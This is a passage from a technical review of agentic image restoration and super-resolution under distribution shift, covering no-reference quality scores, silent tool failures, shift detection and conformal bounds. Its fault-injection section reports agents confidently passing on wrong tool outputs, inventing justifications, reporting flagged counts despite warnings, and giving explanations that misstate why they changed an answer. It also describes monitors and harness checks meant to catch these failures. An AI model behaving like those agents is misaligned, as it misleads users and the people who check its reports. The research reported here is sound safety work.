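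On 200 test images with artificial damage, RestoreAgent's plans ranked on average in the top 12.9% of all possible plans. Plans made by hand by a researcher with over five years' experience in the field averaged in the top 19.5%, and random plans in the top 34.7%. Despite the gap in rank between RestoreAgent and the researcher, their average PSNRs were close, at 22.61 dB and 22.51 dB.

In tests on noisy, JPEG-compressed pictures, RestoreAgent gained more from matching its tools to the strength of the damage than from choosing their order. It has three denoisers, for weak, medium and strong noise, and two tools for JPEG artefacts. When it chose both the models and their order, it scored 25.32 dB. Choosing the models at random lowered the score by 0.42 dB, to 24.90 dB, while randomising only the order lowered it by 0.08 dB, to 25.24 dB.

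RestoreAgent normally plans once, at the start. It can also re-examine the image after each step and undo the step if the result is bad, because its training examples include badly processed pictures with the answer "Rollback". On pictures with four kinds of damage, checking and undoing steps improved the average rank from 5.7 to 4.5 out of 287 possible plans. Chen and colleagues call the improvement modest and say the initial plans were already strong. The test used just 20 images, again with artificial damage.

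Distribution shift greatly narrowed their choice of tools. They say that restoration models often do much worse, or don't respond properly, "when faced with even minor variations in image degradation patterns". They therefore looked for models that generalized well, and they note that the ones they used weren't the latest. They trained their denoisers on random blur and other kinds of noise as well as Gaussian noise, so that the denoisers could handle mixed damage.

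RestoreAgent has only one tool each for deraining, dehazing, motion deblurring and low-light enhancement. If one of these tools fails on images from a new camera, RestoreAgent can run it at a different point in the chain but has no substitute for it. The benchmark understates how fragile an ordinary toolbox would be, because the team excluded brittle models before testing.

When the team added a snow-removal model, they had to fine-tune the planner again. This took half an hour, and the new plans were better than the researcher's. But the fine-tuning also required artificially snowy pictures paired with their clean originals, and an engineer may not have such pairs for the damage a new scanner introduces.

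### 4KAgent on satellite, microscope and medical images

*Agentic Any Image to 4K Super-Resolution* (Zuo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that its agent, 4KAgent, can enlarge any kind of image, including satellite, microscope and medical images, without retraining. If true, this would be strong evidence that agents can overcome distribution shift.

4KAgent has tools for nine tasks and can plan, check and undo steps much as AgenticIR does. But in nearly all the scientific tests, Zuo and colleagues set the task to super-resolution in advance. The agent then runs every super-resolution model in the chosen part of its toolbox and keeps the output with the highest quality score. It doesn't diagnose damage or plan a sequence of steps, so these tests measure how well it picks among about five super-resolution models.

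Most of the inputs were also easy in one respect, because the tools had trained on similar degradation even though the content was new to them. The team made these inputs by shrinking good images with bicubic downsampling, which is how developers usually make training data for standard super-resolution models. The table compares 4KAgent's fidelity profile, the more cautious of its two main settings, with the best model in each test that had trained on that kind of image.

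| Images | Source of the small images | Best model trained on such images (dB) | 4KAgent (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer pathology, 4× | shrunk by software | 29.96 | 29.75 |
| Ultrasound (MMUS1K), 4× | shrunk by software | 30.68 | 33.58 |
| Retina, 4× | shrunk by software | 37.72 | 41.52 |
| Cells under a fluorescence microscope, 8× | separate microscope scans | 29.43 | 34.86 |
| Satellite and aerial (DOTA), 4× | shrunk by software | 32.83 | 31.36 |
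| Satellite (WorldStrat), 4× | a different satellite | 26.19 | 22.35 |

Some of these results are surprisingly good. On the retina images, 4KAgent scores 16.3 dB above bicubic interpolation, or about 43 times less squared error. On the ultrasound images, 4KAgent reaches 33.58 dB, while HAT, a close relative of a model in 4KAgent's own toolbox, scores 28.08 dB, slightly below bicubic interpolation. The microscope result is also odd, because the 15 competing models had trained on images from that dataset and the real scans contain noise that standard super-resolution models don't learn to remove. Differences in how the inputs were prepared or the scores computed could produce gaps like these. An independent test that ran all the models on the same files would show whether they did.

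WorldStrat is the most realistic of the satellite tests because its low- and high-resolution images come from different satellites (Sentinel-2 and SPOT). 4KAgent did clearly worse on it than a model trained on aerial images. Even on the artificially shrunk DOTA images, 4KAgent did worse than HAT-L, one of its own tools, which scored 33.07 dB when used alone.

In the medical tests, the team measured similarity to the original image, and none of the tests involved a diagnosis. As the section on recognition showed, a small mark that a diagnosis depends on can disappear with almost no effect on PSNR.

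The tests also leave out harder problems in which the software has to invert the sensing process, as in accelerated MRI. VarNet checks its reconstruction against the scanner's measurements, but 4KAgent's tools can't, because they take only a finished image and return another. If a reconstruction has added a false edge to a scan, the tools can sharpen that edge, but changing the tools or their order won't recover the measurements that contradict it. 4KAgent's success on finished X-ray and ultrasound images is therefore no evidence that an agent could reconstruct images from an unfamiliar scanner.

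### No-reference scores as judges

4KAgent chooses among its tools by a formula that needs no clean reference. Part of the score comes from a model that predicts which picture people would prefer. The rest is

Q = [(1 − NIQE/10) + MUSIQ/100 + MANIQA + CLIP-IQA] / 4

where NIQE is another no-reference score, for which lower is better. If the total is 0.5 or less, the agent undoes the step. So the formula does the inspector's job, and it too can fail on unfamiliar images.

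We can test this directly on WorldStrat, because Zuo and colleagues report scores for all five tools in the perception profile, 4KAgent's other main setting, which favours attractive detail. We calculated Q from those scores, leaving out the preference model.

| Model | Q (higher is better) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffBIR | 0.484 | 20.65 | 0.678 |
| PiSA-SR | 0.445 | 23.93 | 0.458 |
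| OSEDiff | 0.403 | 25.97 | 0.446 |
| SwinIR | 0.243 | 27.91 | 0.347 |
| HAT-GAN | 0.235 | 27.08 | 0.320 |
| 4KAgent's choices | 0.473 | 20.15 | 0.636 |

Q ranks the five tools in the reverse order of LPIPS and almost the reverse order of PSNR. One of 4KAgent's tools scored 27.91 dB, but the agent's choices averaged 20.15 dB. That is lower than any of the five tools scored alone, so picking a tool at random would have given more accurate images.

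This comparison may be partly unfair to the sharper tools, because images from two satellites don't line up perfectly and differ in colour, and a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place lowers PSNR more than a blurred one. But the DOTA images have no such misalignment, and in the smaller-image test on them 4KAgent again scored below all five of its tools, with 24.92 dB against 28.90 for SwinIR. The same happened on AID, another aerial collection, though not in the other two 4× tests.

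Users who choose the perception profile have accepted some loss of accuracy. Zuo and colleagues used the fidelity profile for the microscope and medical tests, but that profile only swaps in more cautious tools, and the agent still chooses among them with the same quality score.

No-reference scores can also be high for images with convincing but false detail. Zuo and colleagues enlarged 20 real photographs by a factor of 16 and compared nine methods. Running DiffBIR directly at this scale gave the best NIQE and MANIQA scores, yet they say its results were often unrealistic and sometimes changed what the scene showed. A learned score measures how much a picture looks like a good photograph, so an invented rock face can score as well as a real one.

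Choosing the highest of several scores makes the problem worse. Suppose five tools produce equally good images and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The highest score will be about 1.16σ too high on average, because the agent tends to pick the image whose quality is most overestimated. Adding more tools increases this bias. If the score is also systematically higher for images with false texture, the agent will favor the tool that produces the most of it.

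The team's ablation fits this pattern. On group C of AgenticIR's test images, they compared choosing by quality score with AgenticIR's method of accepting the first good result. Choosing by score raised MUSIQ from 54.0 to 55.6 and CLIP-IQA from 0.485 to 0.523, but both metrics are part of that score. On the metrics that compare the result with the clean original, LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.438 to 0.427, while PSNR barely changed and SSIM fell from 0.579 to 0.563. Running every tool is also slow. The quickest case took 51 seconds per image, and restoring and enlarging small pictures to 4096 × 4096 pixels took 26 minutes.

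For faces, 4KAgent also scores how well the restored face matches the original person, a sensible safeguard against a restorer that replaces someone's features with typical ones. But this score has a listed weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the quality scores. Because it ranges from −1 to 1, it can change the total by at most 0.002, so it will hardly ever affect the choice.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They warn that super-resolution models can add plausible but incorrect details, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a clinic. They also say existing scores may stop matching human judgment as images approach 4K resolution. For AI-generated pictures enlarged to that size, they computed MUSIQ on small patches because the usual version seemed to miss fine detail.

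RestoreAgent avoids no-reference scores by learning from clean originals, but that restricts it to damage its developers can simulate. For super-resolution, an engineer can also check the output without a learned score or a clean original, by shrinking it back to the size of the input and rejecting it if the two differ too much. This would catch a tool that shifts the colours or changes large shapes, but not an error like the misplaced path in the earlier Sentinel-2 example.

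## Fault-injection tests and field reports of silent tool failures

When an expert model fails on unfamiliar images, the model controlling it usually gets no error message. A denoiser still returns an image of the right size, and a detector still returns a list of boxes. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026), a network that outlines lesions in breast ultrasound scans marked lesions in 5 of 17 healthy images and returned an empty outline for three images that contained one. For another network, trained to outline skin lesions, the average overlap score (1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.883 on its original collection to 0.862 on a new one. But the share of images with errors away from the lesion's edge rose from 40.3% to 59.0%, mainly because the new lesions were larger and the network drew them too small.

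Researchers use fault injection to test whether a controlling model detects silent tool failures. They replace a tool's output with a wrong one in the same format and record what the model does next. Because they know the right answer, they can tell whether the model corrected the error, reported that it had no answer, or passed the error on. They also run the tool without the fault to identify models that avoid errors only by rejecting every tool output.

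### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result whose digit, magnitude or sign had been deliberately changed. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower than with no calculator.

Hints helped the weaker models most. When the prompt included a warning that the tool could be wrong, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%. A checklist of things to verify and a confidence score gave broadly similar gains. However, the researchers computed the confidence score from the correct answer, so worse errors got lower scores, whereas a real network can be confident when it is wrong.

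In another test, the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. Without hints, their accuracy ranged from 62% to 92%. With hints, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

The second setting was a simulated household robot whose object detector made its own mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the camera image and had to reject detections that misidentified an object needed for the task. Their F1 scores were between 56 and 69 out of 100, and no hint raised a score by more than 2 points. If half the detections were wrong, a model that rejected all of them would get an F1 of 67 for spotting errors, so these scores may be little better than those from rejecting everything. Both models are now old, but the contrast with arithmetic is plausible because a language model can roughly check a sum by itself.

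### Silent faults in data services

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) measured how common silent faults are in 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). They sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter or a mistyped date. Eleven of the APIs returned at least one wrong result marked as a success. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

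They then built a benchmark of 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records and made the catalogue return wrong counts in six ways. Seven open-weight models, working as agents without safeguards, gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of the faulted runs. On nine of the real APIs, with one filter misnamed in the documentation, the error rate was 89.8%.

The table shows the benchmark results with the safeguards Dip and colleagues added. The "consistency check" sends extra queries to test whether the counts contradict each other.

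| Safeguard | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% |
| A second model judges the result and advises the agent | 71.7% |
| The second model can block the result | 70.8% |
| The second model has the consistency check and advises | 71.2% |
| The second model has the consistency check and can block | 6.1% |
| The consistency check produces a warning | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
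| Software withholds a result that fails the check | 1.7% |

The second model was almost useless without the consistency check, because a wrong count looks like any other number. With the check, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those flagged runs. They often did so knowingly. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to abstain helped some models much more than others, and between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model.

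### Taking the decision away from the model

The last row of the table is SilentGuard, which puts the decision in the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent's tool calls. For a question with two conditions, A and B, its main check is

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the count that the API returns. Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, 30 of which passed quality control. A working API returns 30, 70 and 100, which add up. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 100 each time, and 100 + 100 isn't 100.

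When a count fails a check, the harness repeats the request once. If the second count also fails, the harness removes the number before the agent receives it. The harness accepts only a count that has passed. SilentGuard also has checks learned from earlier correct responses, but failing one of these only triggers a warning because they can raise false alarms.

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In runs with faults, 95.8% ended without a count, and the share with correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy without faults stayed at 84.9%. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of runs were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

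The main check can still raise a false alarm if the API counts A and B correctly but mishandles "not". It also misses any fault that keeps the equation true. On six new kinds of fault, written after the team had finalized the method, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. The team also tried a version that recalculated failed counts in a different way, but on the new faults it labelled 49 wrong repairs as verified.

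On the nine real APIs, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but a simpler rule accounts for most of that reduction. Rejecting any request with a parameter not on the API's published list reduced wrong answers to 21.0% on its own.

Newer models still need enforcement. Without a safeguard, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted benchmark runs. A warning reduced this to 11.3% for one version, but the other two still gave wrong counts more than half the time. With SilentGuard, each was wrong in at most 1.4% of runs.

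### Partial data and confident answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected both visible and silent faults into real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 faulted runs, four agents recovered the correct answer in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. They confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model:

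| Fault | Correct | Confidently wrong | Admitted failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine kinds of fault | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

An image model working out of distribution resembles the fault in the first row, because its output is usable but partly wrong. The 38.3% may be too low, since this fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In a comparison that kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned, agents were confidently wrong in 35.2% of cases with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

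Their remedy, the Monitor, combines a stronger language model with code that checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals. It raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. SilentGuard also sends rejected answers back, but it ends with "cannot be determined" if no count passes its check. The Monitor only instructs the agent to correct a rejected answer, which the agent may revise and resubmit once.

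The Monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. Even when it does act, it may find no error, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows. The Monitor also rejected some correct answers because its code interpreted the question incorrectly. An earlier version that relied on the language model's judgement was worse, rejecting 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

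### One production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system in daily use. In one, a malformed character caused error messages to be mixed into the notes a language model was summarising. The model turned them into a report on a crisis at Hugging Face, an AI company, and the system sent it to the user. In another failure, which lasted 60 days, diagnostic programs had no permission to read a disk and returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

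The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks, but a person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand would have prevented none of them. He judged that the checks added afterwards would block 13 (87%) from recurring.

Wu's study of one deployment, published with the full incident reports, can show that a failure happened and how, but not how common such failures are elsewhere. Wu, the sole author, classified the incidents with help from the AI model that had co-developed the system and drafted the paper, and nobody independent repeated the work. The sample includes only failures that got past the tests and were eventually found, so the tests were bound to look ineffective. The 87% is also unsurprising, because Wu added those checks in response to the same incidents.

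Wu acknowledges that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive user. It is still worrying for image pipelines that pass a restored picture straight to a detector, because a person may never look at the picture.

### False reports from vision tools

These faults occur mostly in text and data services. A false tool report can also mislead a vision-language model, even though the model could in principle check the report against the picture. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked one such model whether an object was visible in photographs that did contain it. The average probability of "yes" was 0.993 with a correct detector report and 0.142 with a false report that the object was absent. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the lower figure only to 0.461.

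Real tool errors did less damage in the same study. When a tool was wrong and the model had been right, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This estimate is rough because two runs of the automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, an image-analysis tool returned the opposite finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its correct answer in 83.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in only 7.7% (1 of 13). But Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it was mostly ignoring the tool. When the models changed their answers, their explanations usually cited the image, which would mislead anyone checking them.

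That pilot created its false findings by reversing correct answers, not by running a real network. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) used a trained network, but one that classified items in a graph rather than images. Agreement with the network rose from 0.60 to 0.98 with larger language models, so stronger controllers do not reliably defer less to their tools.

Robot experiments more closely resemble a chain of vision tools. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), dropping 60% of an object detector's reports lowered a robot's success rate from 96.4% to 70.6%, and success declined more gradually in versions with a backup locator. But a missing detection is easier to notice than a misplaced one. *VLA^2* (2025) reports that a detector often missed or misplaced objects, partly because of a natural mismatch between its reference pictures, which came from the web, and its camera views, which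 came from a simulator. The robot could then get stuck on the first step. This is a proposed explanation for a low score, not the result of a controlled test.

None of these experiments tests whether the controlling model detects a restoration model's failure on pictures from an unfamiliar camera. A direct test could give AgenticIR only the Gaussian-trained denoiser and compare how often it accepts the denoised versions of iPhone pictures and of pictures with Gaussian noise.

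### Consistency checks for images

Software testers call SilentGuard's equation a metamorphic relation, a rule linking a program's outputs that must hold whatever the right answer is. Shrinking a super-resolution output back to the size of its input, as suggested earlier, tests one case of a similar rule for restoration: applying a known degradation A to the restored image x̂ should give back the input y, apart from noise. The average squared difference is

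r = mean of (y − Ax̂)²

If r is much larger than the noise variance, the tool has probably changed real content. If r is much smaller, the tool has left most of the noise in place.

Both mistakes occurred in earlier examples. The single-number denoiser trained on strong noise halved almost clean data, which gives r ≈ 0.25 when the noise variance is only 0.01. The Gaussian-trained denoiser made the opposite mistake on iPhone pictures, which had a squared error of about 0.0006. It changed them by less than 0.00001, far too little to remove the noise. Both checks work without a clean reference but require the noise level, and the RENOIR tests showed that a standard estimate of that level can be well off on real cameras.

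A wrong A can also make a good restoration fail the check, and the new camera may have changed A. Any detail that A erases can be wrong without affecting r, as with the misplaced path in the satellite example. In a chain, comparing each tool's output with its own input won't reveal mistakes that an earlier tool made. To catch them, the software would have to keep the original image and know the combined degradation. The check is therefore most useful where engineers know the measurement process well, as in accelerated MRI.

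Other checks on data services have image counterparts too:

| Data service | Image pipeline | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject parameters that aren't in the published list | Reject images outside a tool's stated resolution, format or noise type | Differences that the tool's description doesn't cover |
| Test whether partial counts add up | Count objects in each half of a picture and compare with the whole | Objects missed both times |
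| Send a related query | Flip the picture, restore it, flip it back and compare | Failures that occur in both versions |
| Check against rules learned from good responses | Use a no-reference quality score or a statistical shift detector | Convincing false texture |

The first row may be the best place to start, since the equivalent rule accounted for most of the benefit on real APIs. Repeating the same call to a deterministic network wouldn't help.

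Image checks need tolerances, so they can't be as exact as SilentGuard's equation. Dip and colleagues estimate a learned check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2) after it has passed on n good examples, and withhold a result only if that estimate is at most 1%. By that rule, an image check would have to pass on at least 98 good restorations before the harness could act on it.

Withholding a result does less harm in an image pipeline, because the software can pass on the unrestored image, as TaskGuard does. AgenticIR also applies fixed rules to its inspector's grades, but the inspector works only from the pictures, somewhat like the second model without the consistency check. The inspector's task is easier than that model's, because damage is often visible in a picture, while a wrong count looks normal. In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), a system for outlining structures in medical scans, a separate model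 looks for errors in the outline, and the software makes only the corrections that the user approves.

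## Trials of shift detection and test-time adaptation

A shift detector needs only examples, whereas the consistency checks in the previous section need a rule that every correct restoration obeys. The detector compares a new image, or a tool's response to that image, with what was normal during development, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) distinguishes between detecting inputs unlike the training data and predicting whether an output is correct. A score that works well for detecting unusual inputs can still be a poor predictor of errors. Noise at a level of 60 was new to Perceive-IR but lowered its performance by only an estimated 0.3 dB, so an alarm would have been of little use. Conversely, every network in the 2019 fastMRI competition missed a small meniscus tear, although nothing about the scan's source had changed.

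### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detectors measure distance in feature space. A developer runs the training images through a network, records the average and spread of their features, and scores each new image by its distance from that average. There is some evidence that such distances track error. The MRI networks of Lin and Heckel did better on collections whose images resembled some of the training images. But that comparison was between whole collections, so it doesn't show whether distance can identify the badly reconstructed scans within a collection. Features can also respond to harmless differences, so a snowy landscape can score as distant even if the denoiser handles snow well.

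Other detectors use a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this to CT scans made from few viewing angles. The software computes a rough image, adds noise, and has a diffusion model trained on familiar scans remove it. A familiar image should come back nearly unchanged, while an unfamiliar one drifts towards the training data. The drift also depends on how much noise the software added, so it repeats the process at 12 noise levels and converts each error into a Z-score:

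Z = (error − average error on familiar images) / (standard deviation of those errors)

If familiar images have an average error of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, an error of 0.032 gives Z = 3. The final score is the average of the 12 values. The missing angles also leave streaks in the rough image, and the diffusion model may remove these streaks even from a familiar scan. One variant therefore simulates the same sparse scan on the diffusion model's output before comparing the two images, so that both contain streaks.

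Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, measure the shift of a whole source. They take two diffusion models, one trained on the old source and one on images like those now in use, and run both as denoisers on the same noisy images. If D_old and D_new are the outputs at noise level σ, the relative entropy between the two sources is

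∫ E‖D_new − D_old‖² / σ³ dσ

The single-number denoiser shows why the outputs differ. With a noise variance of 1, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.5 if the signal has variance 1 and by 0.8 if the signal has variance 4. For an input of 2, these denoisers return 1.0 and 1.6.

The formula normally requires clean images from the new source. Shoushtari and colleagues prove that damaged images are enough under certain conditions, including that the measurements together cover every part of the image. In tests on pictures with erased patches and on MRI at 4× acceleration, their estimate closely followed the value computed from clean images. When the test images were photographs of faces, it correctly ranked a model trained on faces in artworks as closer to them than models trained on animals or microscope images.

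The method still needs a diffusion model of the new source, which a hospital with a new scanner is unlikely to have. It also averages over many measurements, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular scan.

### Predicting errors from the output

Output-side methods check a model's output for signs of failure. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) reconstructs a CT image several times, each time from a different random subset of the measurements. If the object is unlike the training data, the model may distort each reconstruction differently, so the results vary more. The test used a model trained on handwritten zeros and applied it to all ten digits. This is an easy case, because the difference between a 0 and a 7 is much larger than most differences between scanners.

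Models can also disagree because an image is difficult. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) compared the features of an image classifier with those of CLIP and found low agreement mostly on images that were complex or contained several objects. Low agreement is therefore useful for predicting mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish shift from difficulty. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct result either, since models trained on the same data may share the same mistakes.

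Researchers often judge an uncertainty score by how well it separates datasets. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) scores an eye image by rebuilding it from two layers of a glaucoma-detection network and measuring the difference between the two versions. This score separated the glaucoma data from other datasets better than earlier scores did. That is good evidence that it detects unfamiliar images, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the network misdiagnoses the images with high scores.

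*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted uncertainty with actual error. Two further networks take VarNet's reconstruction and learn a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. The difference between the bounds is the predicted uncertainty. For a bound that 95% of pixels should stay below, a pixel above the bound adds 19 times as much to the training loss as one the same distance below it.

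At 4× acceleration, the average correlation between this width and the true error was 0.91 on brain scans and 0.80 on knee scans. For a simpler network trained to predict the size of the error directly, it was only 0.69 and 0.24. So the width indicates where a reconstruction is wrong, at least on scans from the same collections and with the same sampling pattern as the training scans. These correlations don't show how well it works on another scanner.

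The design also limits which errors it can flag. The two networks receive only the reconstruction, and they can move each bound away from a pixel's reconstructed brightness by at most that brightness. A final calibration step then multiplies the distance by 1.54 for brains at 4×. A pixel reconstructed at 0.05 therefore has an upper bound of at most 0.05 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.127. If VarNet has erased a spot there whose true brightness was 0.3, the interval can't include the true value, whatever the networks output.

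### False alarms in chains and deployed systems

Suppose each of four tools in a chain has a detector that wrongly stops 5% of normal images. If these errors are independent, the chain stops 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of normal images. If the detectors tend to stop the same images, the total is lower, but never below 5%.

If the detectors make mistakes independently, each can stop only about 1.3% of normal images if the total false-alarm rate is to return to 5%. This lower limit also makes each detector miss more real shifts. If scores follow a bell curve and a shift raises them by two standard deviations, a detector catches 64% of shifted images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 41% at 1.3%.

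A detector for a later tool should also be trained on the pipeline's own intermediate outputs. One trained on camera photographs could flag every denoised image. A detector could also miss a real shift, because a denoiser that smooths everything can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. At least one detector should therefore examine the original image.

False alarms are a practical problem in deployed systems. Shankar and Parameswaran describe engineers who run a separate statistical test on every feature to compare live data with training data. With 1,000 features and a 5% threshold, we would expect about 50 alarms even when nothing has changed. Large datasets make this worse because the tests detect differences too small to matter. With a million values in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a maximum gap of about 0.002 between the two cumulative distributions significant at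 the 5% level.

They propose estimating the pipeline's accuracy instead, by dividing the data into groups. In their example, a model that predicts taxi tips was 80% accurate on one neighbourhood in training and 50% on another. If the live data contain 100 rides from the first and 500 from the second, the estimated accuracy is

(0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600 = 55%

An image pipeline could group images by noise level or scanner model. The estimate is valid only if accuracy within each group stays the same, and there is no measured accuracy to reuse for a scanner that never appeared in the test data.

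### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds how large a tool's error may be, which an alarm does not. The bound comes from the errors the tool made on a calibration set of images with clean references. With 99 calibration errors, for example, the 90th smallest is a bound that holds 90% of the time if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The new image's error is then equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the sorted calibration errors, and in 90 of those positions it is no larger than the bound.

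This works for any tool, because a bad tool gets a large bound. With n calibration errors sorted from smallest to largest and a target of 90%, the bound is the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. This requires at least nine images, and with exactly nine, the bound is the largest error.

The 90% is an average over all images. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't guarantee the same coverage for every subgroup. For example, if the bound holds for 95% of scans from a hospital's main machine and 45% of those from an older machine that makes a tenth of the scans, the overall coverage is still 90%.

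The same work proves that error rates add up when two conformal predictions must both be right. By the same reasoning, if four tools each have a 90% bound, the guarantee that all four bounds hold at once is only 60%. Raising it to 90% requires a 97.5% bound for each tool, which needs at least 39 calibration images per tool. Calibrating each tool would also require the correct version of every intermediate state, which rarely exists. Engineers can avoid both problems by treating the chain as a single tool and calibrating on its final errors.

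### How a shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bound is about 0.9. If the errors from a new camera are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same bound covers only 45% of its images (0.9/2). Without clean references from that camera, the software would still report 90% coverage.

Experiments on image classifiers show the same kind of failure. In these experiments, the classifier predicts a set of labels, and coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label. In *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022), a method calibrated for 90% coverage reached only 68% when the classes stayed the same but the subtypes within them changed. Methods that gave smaller sets tended to lose more coverage.

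*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that even minor image corruption often pushed coverage below the target. Motion blur tended to reduce coverage the most and brightness changes the least. Some large transformers, combined with a method that adapts the size of its prediction sets, stayed within a few percentage points of the target up to medium corruption. The loss of coverage may therefore be small, but users have no guarantee that it will be.

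The guarantee can fail even when the input looks no different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) kept the same images and changed only how common each diagnosis was, and coverage again fell below the target. It recommends a new calibration set for each new setting, which takes far less data than retraining. With 20 aligned pairs from a phone, about as many as Jaroensri and colleagues collected, the 19th smallest error gives a valid 90% bound, although another 20 pairs might give quite a different bound.

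### Weighted and shift-aware bounds

Weighted versions correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose 90% of the calibration images have little noise and errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the other 10% are very noisy and have errors spread evenly between 1 and 2. The bound that covers 90% of the calibration images is then 1. If half of the new images are very noisy, that bound covers only 50% of the new images. A weighted version counts each noisy calibration image 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each of the others 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times, which raises the bound to 1.8. The new bound covers all the images with little noise and 80% of the noisy ones, or 90% in total.

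To compute these weights, an engineer must know how much more common each kind of input has become, and unlabelled images from the new source may be enough to estimate this. But the errors within each group must also stay the same, and the engineer can't check this with unlabelled images. If the calibration set contained no very noisy images, weighting could not make up for their absence.

A different approach assumes a limit on the size of the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested such methods on corrupted photographs. As the corruption grew, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage than the shift-aware methods did. Users of these methods must choose a budget for the expected shift in advance. A larger budget gives larger prediction sets, and a strong enough corruption exceeds any fixed budget. In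 the uniform example, someone who budgets for errors to double would use a bound of 1.8. This covers 90% of the new camera's images but is needlessly wide for the old camera, where no error exceeds 1.

It is also possible to calibrate without clean references. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which calculates a denoiser's expected squared error from noisy images and the noise level. For the single-number denoiser with factor a, it is

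(1 − a)² · (average of y²) + (2a − 1)s

The denoiser trained at s = 0.1 has a factor of 0.909. On data with s = 1, the average of y² is 2, and the formula gives 0.835, the same error as in the theory section. But if the software still uses s = 0.1, the formula gives 0.098. The extra noise from a new camera could therefore go unnoticed.

### Test-time training for MRI

Detection can at best stop a bad result, whereas test-time adaptation tries to produce a better one. The gap measurements in the first section come from a trial of one such method, test-time training, by Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues. They turn the previous section's consistency check into a self-supervised loss, which needs no clean image:

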